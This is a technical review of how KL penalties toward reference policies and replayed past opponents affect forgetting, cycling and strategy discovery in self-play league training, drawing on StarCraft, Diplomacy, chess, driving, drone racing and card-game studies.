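Main exploiters play against the main agents, or against their earlier versions when the current ones are too strong. A copy of the exploiter joins the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after about a day if it doesn't. The exploiter then resets to the imitation policy. League exploiters play against all past players and look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Each time a league exploiter adds a copy to the league, it has a 25% chance of resetting to the imitation policy, while main agents never reset.

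A reset deliberately makes an exploiter forget, but this does no harm because its frozen copy stays in the league and the main agents keep playing against it. An exploiter also doesn't need to be robust. It only has to beat the current main agents, even if any other player could stop the trick it uses. Restarting from the imitation policy lets it specialise again from a broad set of human strategies instead of the single strategy its last version used.

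The league trained 12 agents for 44 days and created almost 900 players. The final main agents played anonymously on the game's public server, where they ranked above 99.8% of human players.

### What AlphaStar's ablations measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and no exploiters except in tests of the exploiters themselves. Each run lasted at most 10¹⁰ steps, about 5% of a main agent's training in the full league. They measured playing strength as an Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, and forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

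| Opponents in training | Lowest win rate against past versions | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 46% | 1519 |
| Uniform draw from the whole history | 69% | 1143 |
| Prioritised draw | 70% | 1273 |
| Half prioritised draw, half latest version | 71% | 1540 |

An agent that learned nothing would score about 50% on the forgetting measure, because all its past versions would be copies of itself. Self-play against the latest version scored below 50%, yet it had the second-highest Elo rating, only 21 points below that of the mixed rule. The ratings therefore hardly reflect the difference in forgetting.

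Replaying old opponents raised the lowest win rate by 23 to 25 points. Drawing them uniformly lowered Elo by 376 points in a run of fixed length. Prioritising recovered 130 of those points, and returning half the games to self-play recovered the rest. The three rules that use old opponents differ by at most 2 points on forgetting, which is too little to rank them.

A separate set of runs varied the use of human data:

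| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation policy, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1400 |
| The same, plus the strategy statistic z | 1540 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty gained just 84 points over the policy it started from. The penalty added 380 points, and z added another 140. This is strong evidence that the penalty made AlphaStar a better player, but there are several possible reasons. The penalty may have kept the agent exploring strategies that pay off only after long practice, protected skills that early training would have damaged, reduced cycling between strategies, or kept the agent from forgetting how to beat old opponents. Any of these would raise its rating against fixed test agents, so the rating alone can't distinguish between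 them.

The experiments compared forgetting only across rules for choosing opponents, and judged the penalty only by Elo. The two tables share one run, rated 1540, which used the penalty and z. The description of the setup implies that the other three rules for choosing opponents ran with the same settings. If so, the agent that scored 46% also had the penalty, and a frozen imitation policy did not make old opponents unnecessary. No run without the penalty has a reported lowest win rate, so it is unknown how much worse the agent would have done without it.

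The missing experiment would train agents with and without the penalty, each with and without old opponents, and report the lowest win rate for each of the four combinations. The results could still be misleading, because a strong penalty makes an agent change less. Its snapshots then resemble each other and its win rates against them move toward 50%, which could raise a low score even if the agent hasn't retained any particular skill.

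In the same small setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. These are also gains in playing strength.

### Cycles in the full league

Evidence from the full league is less controlled but larger in scale. Vinyals and colleagues found around 3,000,000 strategic cycles that included an exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone, counting a cycle only if each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Exploiters made up roughly two thirds of the league, so by chance, cycles with an exploiter would be about 30 times as common as cycles of three main agents, but they were about 15,000 times as common.

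Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones. The researchers computed the equilibrium mixture of all players at successive points in training and found that it gave most of its weight to recent players, which they take as a sign of little forgetting or cycling. But the main agents had old opponents, games reserved for forgotten players, exploiters, the penalty and z all at once. The result shows that the combination worked, but it can't be credited to any one part.

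### Two later StarCraft leagues

Researchers at Tencent built two leagues on AlphaStar's design with much less computing power, and both changed the reference policies.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, began by copying AlphaStar's league for a single race, Zerg. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. The copy followed AlphaStar's training method, which includes the penalty toward an imitation policy, so that penalty did not keep the agent using a broad range of human strategies. The researchers attribute the narrow play to insufficient exploration.

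One of their remedies was to use several reference policies. They refined the imitation policy on six sets of human games, each built around a particular unit or strategy, and started specialised exploiters from the resulting policies. The penalty pulled each exploiter toward the specialist policy it started from, and had a larger weight than for other agents. This kept the exploiters different from each other without requiring a single agent to retain every strategy.

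Han and colleagues trained their imitation policy with a smaller network and on fewer games than AlphaStar's. It was weaker as a result, and they concluded that holding the main agent close to it slowed improvement. For the last 15 of 57 days, they added a forward KL penalty toward the agent's own snapshot from about 12 hours earlier, applied only in the first four minutes of each game. The agents' ratings then rose faster. In separate seven-day runs, the league with this penalty did much better against the AlphaStar copy than the league without it.

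The result is more convincing than the explanation that the new penalty freed the agent from a weak teacher. The new penalty was added to the old one and did not weaken it. Unless the researchers also reduced the weight on the imitation policy, the improvement probably came from steadier updates. On the final day, the main agent won more than half its games against all of the league's 583 players except a few recent exploiters. That rules out widespread losses to old opponents, but it would not reveal a drop in win rate from 90% to 55%. There is no matching figure for an agent trained without the second penalty.

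*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, introduces ROA-Star, which keeps the imitation policy as the main agent's reference but changes the exploiters. Some exploiters restart from the current main agent and try to perfect one of its most successful strategies. Their reference is the main-agent snapshot they restarted from, presumably because a pull toward the imitation policy would undo the skill they inherited. Other exploiters restart from the imitation policy, keep it as their reference and practise strategies that the main agent carries out badly.

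| League | Main agent's reference | Exploiters' references |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Imitation policy | Imitation policy |
| TStarBot-X | Imitation policy, later joined by a recent snapshot of the agent | Imitation policy or one of six specialist versions |
| ROA-Star | Imitation policy | Imitation policy or a snapshot of the main agent |

ROA-Star finds the badly executed strategies by tracking how far the main agent's build orders deviate from the ones requested through z. This tests whether the agent can still carry out a plan, which can't be seen from match results. For six difficult build orders, Huang and colleagues compared exploiters trained with AlphaStar's extra rewards and with their own stricter ones, measuring how often an exploiter produced the last item after getting everything before it right. The rate was zero for all six with AlphaStar's rewards and 50% to 80% with the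 stricter ones. A reference policy that learned from human play and a reward for imitating a human plan were therefore not enough to produce long, rarely used sequences.

The researchers also trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days with the same computing power and tested both main agents against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star's main agent won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its hardest opponent, while the AlphaStar copy won 70% and 1%. Both used an imitation policy as their reference, so the gap comes from the new exploiters and a module that predicts the opponent's strategy. The test included many players that the AlphaStar copy had never met, so it measures robustness and is weak evidence about forgetting.

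Both teams examined the original AlphaStar's public games for weaknesses. Huang and colleagues point out that strong players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers. AlphaStar may have lost to this attack because it never learned a good defence, rather than because it forgot one. Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar built only four types of unit in games between two Zerg players, although the imitation policy could build every type. AlphaStar played those games without a z to set its strategy, so it may still have been able to play strategies it no longer used.

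### A drone-racing league

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) applied league training to drone racing, using old opponents to guard against forgetting. They trained a policy in simulation to race a small drone against up to three others, then flew it on real drones at up to 22 metres per second.

The learner draws its opponents from its own saved checkpoints 75% of the time, and otherwise from 20 fixed policies. Checkpoint k has a weight of k^0.9, so newer checkpoints are more likely to be drawn, but this preference is much milder than in the weighted rule that Hernandez and colleagues found to cycle. With the 55 or so checkpoints saved by the end of training, the newest gets about 3% of the draws from the agent's history, and the older half gets about a quarter. Geles and colleagues keep the early checkpoints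 so that the agent doesn't forget how to respond to poor flying, which is useful because bad pilots are a collision risk in this sport.

The 20 fixed policies are opponents, not references for the KL penalty. Four of them learned to fly alone as fast as possible and ignore the other agents. The other 16 come from groups of four agents that learned together.

Agents in those groups trained only with current opponents and avoided each other almost perfectly. But when each one raced against copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the race on average, because they had adapted to particular partners. Agents that trained against their own old checkpoints completed about 90% in the same test.

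The researchers also ran 64,000 simulated races among agents from five training methods. Agents trained only against their own checkpoints completed about 80% of the race, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. Adding the fixed policies raised completion further and cut the average lap to 4.96 seconds. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, since two of the five methods had also supplied the fixed policies. The comparison supports using a varied opponent pool, but it doesn't show how much forgetting the old checkpoints prevented, because it doesn't track how a learner's results against its own early checkpoints changed during training.

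## How the strength of the penalty trades stability against new strategies

Han and colleagues concluded that pulling their StarCraft agent toward a weak imitation policy had slowed its improvement. A larger penalty strength λ preserves more of the reference's behaviour but makes it harder for the agent to adopt anything the reference rarely does. Under reverse KL, this difficulty can be quantified with a short calculation.

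### How much better a new action must be

The optimal policy under reverse KL gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). Dividing the probability of a new action by that of an old one gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{new})}{\pi^*(\text{old})}=\frac{\tau(\text{new})}{\tau(\text{old})}\,e^{[Q(\text{new})-Q(\text{old})]/\lambda}.$$

The two actions are equally likely when

$$Q(\text{new})-Q(\text{old})=\lambda\ln\frac{\tau(\text{old})}{\tau(\text{new})}.$$

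If the reference plays the old action a million times as often as the new one, the logarithm of that ratio is 13.8, so the new action must return 13.8λ more than the old one to be played as often. In a game that scores a loss as −1 and a win as +1, returns can differ by at most 2, which happens only when the old action always loses and the new one always wins. With λ above about 0.145, even that difference is too small.

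Most discoveries are worth much less. An opening that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55% adds 0.1 to the expected return:

| Reference plays the old action | Extra return needed | Largest λ if the gain is 2 | Largest λ if the gain is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as often | 2.3λ | 0.87 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 times as often | 6.9λ | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 times as often | 13.8λ | 0.145 | 0.007 |

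The switch from the old action to the new one is fairly abrupt. In the million-to-one case, the new action is played 10% of the time when its advantage is 11.6λ and 90% of the time when it is 16λ. Raising the new action's odds lowers the old action's odds by the same factor, so no value of λ makes a better action easy to adopt and also keeps the one it replaces. This conflict arises only where the two actions compete in the same situation. Where the old action still earns as much as any other, the optimal policy keeps it at any positive λ.

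Forward KL gives different prices. With two actions, the forward-KL optimum makes them equally likely when the new one returns 2λ[τ(old) − τ(new)] more, which is never above 2λ however rare the new action is. But the price rises steeply as the agent comes to rely on the new action. For the million-to-one case:

| New action's share of play | Extra return, reverse KL | Extra return, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
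| 50% | 13.8λ | 2λ |
| 90% | 16.0λ | 10λ |
| 99% | 18.4λ | 100λ |

A forward penalty is therefore small when the agent plays a new action some of the time and large when it gives up the old one. Neither direction of the KL penalty helps the agent find the new action. If the reference plays an action with probability one in a million, an agent that starts out playing like the reference will try it about once in a million visits to the situation.

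### Long plans cost more than single moves

If the training program subtracts the penalty from the reward after each action, the penalties add up over the game, while the agent is rewarded for winning only once. Suppose a new plan takes 50 moves, and at each one the reference plays the usual move ten times as often as the plan's move. The plan must then earn 50 × ln 10 × λ, or about 115λ, more reward than the usual line of play. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a plan that turns a certain loss into a certain win needs a λ of at most 0.017, and one that raises the expected score by 0.1 needs a λ below 0.0009.

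The penalty discourages the plan much less if the program adds it to the loss, state by state. Each decision then involves only its own penalty of 2.3λ, because the estimated returns leave out later penalties. Suppose each situation offers only the usual move and the plan's move, the completed plan is worth an extra 2, and leaving it at any point forfeits the whole gain. If we apply the reverse-KL formula backward from the last move, we find that an agent with λ = 0.2 completes the plan about 97% of the time. With the same λ but the penalty in the reward, the plan would incur a total penalty of 23 for a gain of 2.

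At λ = 0.3, the agent almost never completes the plan, even though the loss includes the penalty. It strays from the final move a little over 1% of the time. This slightly lowers the value of the move before it, so the agent strays from that move slightly more often. Over 50 moves, these reductions in value compound until the early moves are no longer worth playing.

These figures assume that training reaches the point where it would settle. An agent that starts by playing like the reference completes the plan about once in 10⁵² attempts, so in practice it never receives the reward that would justify the first move. It needs another way to discover the plan, such as starting from positions near the plan's end or using a reference that already plays most of it.

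### Diplomacy, chess and Go at different strengths

Jacob and colleagues tried several values of λ in piKL-hedge, their search algorithm for Diplomacy. A player's score ranges from 0 to 1, and seven equal players average 0.143. With λ = 0.1, even a move that raises the expected score from 0 to 1 will be played less often than an alternative that the reference plays more than about 22,000 times as often. With λ = 0.001, a move that the reference plays one-millionth as often as the alternative needs to add only 0.014 to the expected score to be played equally often.

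The researchers measured how well each version predicted human orders in 226 games, and played 700 games per version against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, the search was stronger than the imitation policy and predicted human orders about as well. With λ = 0.001, the search scored about 5% more than a search without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. A likely reason for both gains is that the search applies the penalty to every player, which makes its forecasts of human-like opponents more accurate.

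The gain was less certain when the researchers filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents. The λ = 0.001 version averaged 32.9% and a search without the penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points.

These experiments provide little evidence about very unusual moves. The search drew at most 30 candidate moves per player from the imitation policy, so a one-in-a-million move would almost never have been a candidate, even with λ = 0. Changing λ therefore affected only the choice among fairly familiar moves.

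In chess, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty by changing the search constant c. The table shows how often a search with 50 simulations predicted a human player's move, using a separate imitation model for each rating group. The λ values are calculated with Grill and colleagues' formula, assuming 30 legal moves.

| c | Approximate λ | Players rated 1100 | Players rated 1500 | Players rated 1900 |
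|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model alone | ∞ | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

Weakening the pull toward the imitation model makes the search stronger. It also makes the search more human-like at first, then less so. In both chess and Go, the search at some settings won more than 90% of 1,000 games against the imitation model while predicting human moves better than that model did. Strength and human-likeness initially improve together because the search corrects mistakes that the imitation model makes but the people it copies do not.

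The most accurate λ drops from about 0.44 for the weakest group to 0.18 for the strongest. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. If so, the right λ depends on both the game and the players the reference imitates.

### Replacing one λ with a distribution

Using a single λ means assuming that every player departs from the reference to the same degree. DiL-piKL, the Diplomacy algorithm in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, instead draws a λ for each player at every round of the search. In most turns, it draws from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. Each value represents a type of player, from one who almost always takes the best move to one who mostly follows human habit.

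The mixture gives a more plausible picture of human error. Suppose the reference plays two moves equally often and one is worse than the other. These are the chances that a player chooses the worse one:

| Loss in expected score | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | Mixture of all four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27% | 48% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 38% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.0000002% | 12% | 3% |

With λ = 0.01 a serious blunder is practically impossible, and with λ = 0.1 a player makes the moderate mistake more than a third of the time. The mixture makes serious blunders uncommon but possible, so an agent can exploit one without relying on it.

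The algorithm also uses different λ values to forecast other players' moves and to choose its own. It forecasts with the full distribution of λ values, then plays with λ = 0.0001. At that value, a move a million times less likely than another under the reference policy needs only 0.0014 more expected score to offset the penalty. The agent is therefore almost free to play new moves, while its forecasts of the other players stay close to human play. On the first turn, it plays with λ = 0.01 and also uses larger values in its forecasts, so that its openings are varied and look more human.

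The researchers used this search in self-play to train two agents, using the same frozen imitation policy as the reference throughout. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. The comparison agents included DORA, which learned by self-play from scratch with no penalty, and BRBot, which trained as a best response to six players following the imitation policy.

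In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, each agent played 50 games against six people at a time, none of whom knew which player was the AI. In a separate test, each agent played among a fixed population of other AI agents.

| Agent | Average score among AI agents | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
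| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo rating of the 43 participants who played at least five games, and Diplodocus-Low had the third highest. In the human games, both agents' results differ clearly from DORA's, but not from BRBot's or from each other's. Of three expert players who reviewed anonymised games, two judged Diplodocus-Low the strongest agent, while the third preferred Diplodocus-High and called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

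Another comparison comes closer to measuring forgetting. An agent called DNVI began self-play with networks trained on human games, but had no penalty during self-play. The researchers tested the agents at intervals on about 630 human games that the imitation policy had not trained on. DNVI's play moved away from human play as training went on, so it lost some of an ability it started with. Diplodocus-High, which trained with a penalty toward the imitation policy, kept its accuracy on these games high while its score against six search agents rose considerably. Starting from an imitation policy was not enough to preserve human-like play without the penalty. The researchers did not test whether either agent could still beat its own earlier versions.

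### Human conventions in driving

Self-play drivers can also develop habits that work only among themselves. Since a copy of the same policy drives every other car, they can pass much closer to each other than human drivers would tolerate. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tried to prevent this with a forward KL penalty toward a policy trained to imitate human drivers.

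The training loss gives the penalty a weight w and the usual reinforcement-learning loss a weight 1 − w, which corresponds to λ = w/(1 − w). Of the nine weights tried, from 0.001 to 0.2, 0.06 (λ ≈ 0.064) gave the best overall results. The table compares training at that weight with training without the penalty, on the 200 traffic scenarios used in training. In the replay tests, the agent controls one car and the other cars repeat recorded human trajectories.

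| Test | No penalty | λ ≈ 0.064 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal, among copies | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Collides, among copies | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Reaches its goal, among replays | 72.8% | 83.8% |
| Collides, among replays | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Leaves the road, among replays | 4.3% | 5.6% |

On 10,000 new scenarios, the penalty cut collisions with replayed cars from 27.3% to 14.7% and made the agents' paths deviate about 60% less from the recorded human ones. The agents still reached their goals nearly as often, because a car can usually reach the same place in many ways and the penalty mainly affects which one it uses.

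The trained agents copied some of the reference policy's faults, and the share of cars leaving the road rose with λ. When the simulator replayed the human drivers' recorded actions, more than 12% of cars left the road, because the recordings were noisy and the simulator allowed only 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. The trained agents avoided most of these errors.

A further test with ten random seeds on 50 scenarios suggests that the penalty slightly worsened ordinary performance. Agents trained with the penalty reached their goals 91.1% of the time, against 93.6% without it, and collided in 5.0% of cases instead of 3.3%. These rates are similar to those in the main experiment when agents drove among copies of themselves, but there the penalty was associated with fewer collisions. That small advantage was probably luck, but the gain among replayed human drivers is much larger.

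The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with over a hundred times as much simulated driving. It kept λ at 0.075 and varied the amount of human data behind the reference, so it does not show whether another λ would have done better. All the agents in this table drove among replayed human traffic in unseen scenarios, and a success means reaching the goal without a collision or leaving the road:

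| Human data for the reference | Reference's own success rate | Agent's success rate | At-fault collisions | Leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | – | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 54% | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 67% | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but left the overall success rate almost unchanged, because more cars left the road. With 10 minutes of data, the success rate fell. At a fixed λ, the penalty therefore lowered the success rate less when the reference policy was better, although most of this benefit came with the first 30 minutes of data.

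The remaining collisions were also less severe. With the penalty, 2.0% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% without it. Training on more maps also reduced how often agents with the 30-minute reference caused collisions, from about 14% of scenarios with ten maps to 0.7% with 50,000.

Drivers trained with the penalty took 64 time steps on average to finish an episode, compared with 38 for those trained by self-play alone. Arriving sooner earns more reward, so self-play alone teaches agents to rush. The penalty kept them from this higher-reward strategy, but it also brought their pace much closer to that of the recorded human drivers.

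In both driving studies, the policy's divergence from the reference kept growing throughout training when there was no penalty, though agents with and without the penalty became similarly good at reaching their goals. A levelled-off reward curve therefore does not show that the agent's behaviour has stopped changing.

Both studies measured how compatible the agents were with human driving, not how well they performed against earlier versions of themselves. The agents in the 2026 study started from random parameters, so the penalty introduced conventions they had not learned before.

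### Fixed, decaying and automatic penalties

The driving and Diplomacy agents trained with fixed settings, but the effective strength of the penalty can change during training even when λ is fixed. Like many PPO programs, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's rescales the advantages in each batch so that their standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation was σ before rescaling, the penalty has the same effect as one of strength λσ on the original advantages, so its effective strength changes with σ. With λ = 0.064 and σ = 0.2, for example, the effective strength is about 0.013.

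A decaying λ protects the reference's behaviour early and gives the agent more freedom later. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and halves after every tenth of training, and a new action is worth 0.1 more than the old one but is 1,000 times rarer under the reference. Under reverse KL, the two actions become equally likely when λ reaches 0.014, about halfway through training. By the end, λ is 0.0005, and if an old action earns 0.01 less than the best action, its odds relative to the best are about a billionth of what they were under the reference.

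This schedule suits an agent that might lose a skill before it first needs it, as happened to the robot arm in Wołczyk and colleagues' work. It also removes most of the bias that a fixed penalty adds to the equilibrium. But self-play opponents keep changing until the end of training, and by then the penalty no longer protects skills that the current opponents don't reward.

Another option is to give the policy network λ as an input and vary it during training, so that one network learns to act under many penalty strengths. The simulator in the 2026 driving study has an input for this, but the researchers kept λ at 0.075.

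An automatic rule can adjust λ to keep the measured divergence near a target. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) uses one to train agents for Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game in which a player who draws the bomb card without a card to defuse it loses. The rule doubles λ when the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, halves it when the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and keeps it between 0.00001 and 1.

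In the first phase of training, an agent played 250,000 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The target for the divergence was 0.01. The penalty coefficient λ started at 0.01, rose to its maximum of 1 within about 150 games, and then fell to its minimum, which takes 17 halvings. After the first 6,000 games, λ was at its minimum for 98% of updates. The penalty then had almost no effect, because an extra return of 0.00014 was enough to offset it for an action that the reference policy would choose one time in a million. The divergence ended at 0.0009, about a tenth of the target.

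In later runs, each agent trained in a league against its own snapshots and various fixed opponents, and λ again drifted toward its minimum. The divergence was between 0.006 and 0.016, well below a new target of 0.05. The program also replaced the reference with a newer copy of the agent from time to time, which probably helped keep the measured divergence small even if the agent had moved far in total.

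The rule worked as designed, since it only resists movement beyond the target. But the agent could still lose a rarely used defence without the average divergence reaching the target. If an agent switches completely to an action that the reference plays 10% of the time, the reverse KL in that situation is 2.3. An average of 0.01 therefore allows such a switch in one situation out of 230, if the agent changes nothing else.

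A minimum λ high enough to have an effect would prevent this, but it would also permanently pull the agents toward the reference. Ananda Kumar did not compare runs that differed only in their penalty rule, so the study shows how an automatic λ can switch itself off but not how much the agents forgot as a result.

### A similar trade in the choice of opponents

The same study found that holding an agent to fixed opponents can also involve a trade-off. The league's pool held 30 fixed opponents, including earlier agents, a rule-based program and the random player, plus a growing number of snapshots of the learner. Ananda Kumar trained a baseline agent against this pool, then repeated the training with one change, which was that at least 40% of draws had to come from the fixed opponents alone.

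The 20 highest-rated snapshots from all the training recipes then played each other and four outside players: the random player, the rule-based program and two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The table also includes the recipe that did best among trained agents. In that recipe, the teachers and fixed opponents all came from a single learning algorithm.

| Training recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Win rate against random player | Win rate against rule-based program | Average rank among the 20 |
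|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Baseline with the 40% minimum | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Single-algorithm recipe | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

Training with more games against fixed opponents halved the language models' win rate against the agents and made these agents the hardest for every outside player to beat. But they finished near the bottom among the trained agents. Ananda Kumar's explanation is that agents trained mostly on their own snapshots become good at beating players with a similar style, while training against fixed opponents prepares agents for unfamiliar styles.

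The gain against outsiders is better established than the loss against trained agents. The baseline already ranked 14th on average, so the 40% minimum accounts for a drop of only 3.7 places. The rest of the gap to the best recipe has other causes. Each recipe was run with one random seed, and the two averages cover five and three snapshots. The random player and the rule-based program were also among the fixed training opponents, so the language models were the only opponents in the test that the agents had not trained against.

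Ranks are a crude measure here because 15% of the possible trios among the top 20 agents in an earlier round formed strategic cycles.

In the driving study, agents that trained directly against replayed human traffic caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenarios with such traffic, fewer than the regularised self-play agents did. But they collided in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases when driving among copies of themselves, while self-play agents whose reference policy was trained on at least 30 minutes of human data collided in 0.2% or fewer.

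## Replacing the reference during training

A frozen reference policy contains none of the strategies that an agent learns later, and it pulls harder as the agent moves away from it. Suppose an agent chooses between an old action and a new one that returns 0.1 more. The reference plays the new action 0.1% of the time, and λ = 0.01. Under reverse KL, training favours the new action for as long as this quantity is positive:

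$$\big[Q(\text{new})-Q(\text{old})\big]-\lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{new})}{\pi(\text{old})}-\ln\frac{\tau(\text{new})}{\tau(\text{old})}\right].$$

The difference in returns stays at 0.1. The penalty's pull toward the reference is zero while the agent still plays like the reference, 0.069 when it plays the new action half the time, and 0.091 when it plays it 90% of the time. At about 96%, the pull cancels the difference in returns and the agent stops changing. If the training program then makes the agent's current policy the new reference, the pull drops to zero and the agent can move further.

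A reference that changes during training is called a moving reference. Some programs change it at every update, others only a few times in a run.

### Policy consolidation

The fastest-moving reference is the agent's own policy just before the current update, which many programs already use in a step penalty. That penalty doesn't keep the agent close to any older policy. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) extends it to many timescales. The paper links the agent's policy π₁, the only one that plays, to a chain of hidden networks, π₂ to π_N, each of which changes more slowly than the one before it.

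The design comes from a model of memory in synapses, the connections between neurons. The model treats the strength of a connection as the level of liquid in the first of a row of beakers joined by tubes. Learning adds or removes liquid in the first beaker, and the change slowly spreads to wider beakers further along. Liquid also flows back, partly restoring the first beaker's earlier level. Kaplanis and colleagues had earlier applied this model to each parameter of a network. But a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour, so policy consolidation links action probabilities instead.

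With "old" marking a network just before the update, the training program maximises the usual policy-gradient objective for π₁ minus three penalties:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\omega^{k-1}}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_k^{\text{old}})\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2^{\text{old}})\;+\;\sum_{k=2}^{N}\Big[\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1}^{\text{old}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1}^{\text{old}})\Big].$$

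The first sum contains the step penalties. Their weight is 1/η for the agent and grows by a factor of ω per network. With eight networks and ω = 4, the last network's step penalty is 16,384 times as strong as the agent's. The middle term pulls the agent toward the first hidden network. The last sum pulls each hidden network toward its neighbours. The final network has no slower neighbour, so its last term is zero.

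The researchers tested this in RoboSumo, where two simulated four-legged robots wrestle. Each agent trained only against its latest self, since an agent that learns indefinitely may be unable to store or replay its whole history. The researchers saved snapshots of each agent only for testing, and matched the final agent against them. For comparison, they trained other agents with PPO, limiting each step either with a penalty, at several strengths, or by clipping large changes in probability.

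| Training method | Final agent against its own past versions | Strength compared with policy consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy consolidation | Beats almost all; loses narrowly to a few very late ones | – |
| Step penalty of 0.5 or 1.0 | Loses to a large share | Weaker by the end |
| Step penalty of 2.0 or 5.0 | Little sign of forgetting | Weaker at every stage |
| Automatically adjusted step penalty | Loses to a large share | Slightly weaker by the end |
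| Clipping | Results swing widely | Weaker by the end |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how a KL penalty affects forgetting in self-play. All the step penalties in the table are toward the previous policy, not a frozen one, so the comparison doesn't show how a frozen reference would have done. The agents with penalties of 2.0 and 5.0 may have forgotten little because they changed slowly. That explanation fits policy consolidation less well, because it ended up stronger than those agents and its step penalty for the playing agent was only 0.1. Its protection against forgetting therefore probably came from the chain of policies.

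The evidence is thin, however. Kaplanis and colleagues trained only three agents with policy consolidation and averaged each score over 30 matches. Some of the PPO agents were also stronger than these agents early in training, probably because every hidden network in policy consolidation starts as a copy of the untrained agent, so the chain at first pulls the agent toward untrained play.

The hidden networks don't reliably preserve old strategies. In a separate experiment, the researchers alternated training between two movement tasks for a simulated humanoid and tested all the networks on one of them. Whenever training switched to the other task, every network, including the slowest, got worse at the tested task. The playing agent also almost always outperformed the hidden networks. The program compares networks only in situations that the playing agent reaches, and only one action at a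 time, so a hidden network can influence the agent without being able to complete the task itself.

A long memory was more useful than many networks at intermediate speeds. Shortening the chain from eight networks to four or two, while keeping the slowest one at the same speed, did much less harm than speeding up the slowest one.

Malloy and colleagues use a simpler moving reference, a running average of the agent's own actions across all situations. Each new observation has a weight of 0.001, so the weight of earlier observations halves about every 700 steps. The average records roughly how often the agent takes each action but not in which situations, so it can't preserve a particular response to a particular attack.

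### A new reference every round

*The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026) replaces the reference once per round of self-play between language models. One model sets the difficulty of the next reasoning tasks, and two others, a planner and an executor, try to solve them. The first model gets the highest reward when the solvers succeed in half their attempts, so the tasks get harder as the solvers improve.

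At the start of each round, the program saves a snapshot of all three models, and the snapshots generate all of that round's data. Each model then takes one update with a reverse KL penalty of λ = 0.1 toward its own snapshot. The researchers replace the reference every round because the tasks and solvers change, and an older reference would pull the models away from the policies that generated their training data.

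Removing the penalty lowered the average score on three reasoning tests from 48.0% to 41.7%. The largest fall was from 65.8% to 55.0%, or 13 questions on a 120-question test. Without the penalty, the models' answers also lost their required format or collapsed into a narrow range. Too strong a penalty lowered the scores as well.

These results show that this training run needed some restraint, but not that a moving reference is better than a frozen one, because the researchers did not try a frozen one. The penalty is also close to an ordinary step penalty, since it restrains each update relative to the policy it started from. Yu and colleagues do not claim that the models approach an equilibrium.

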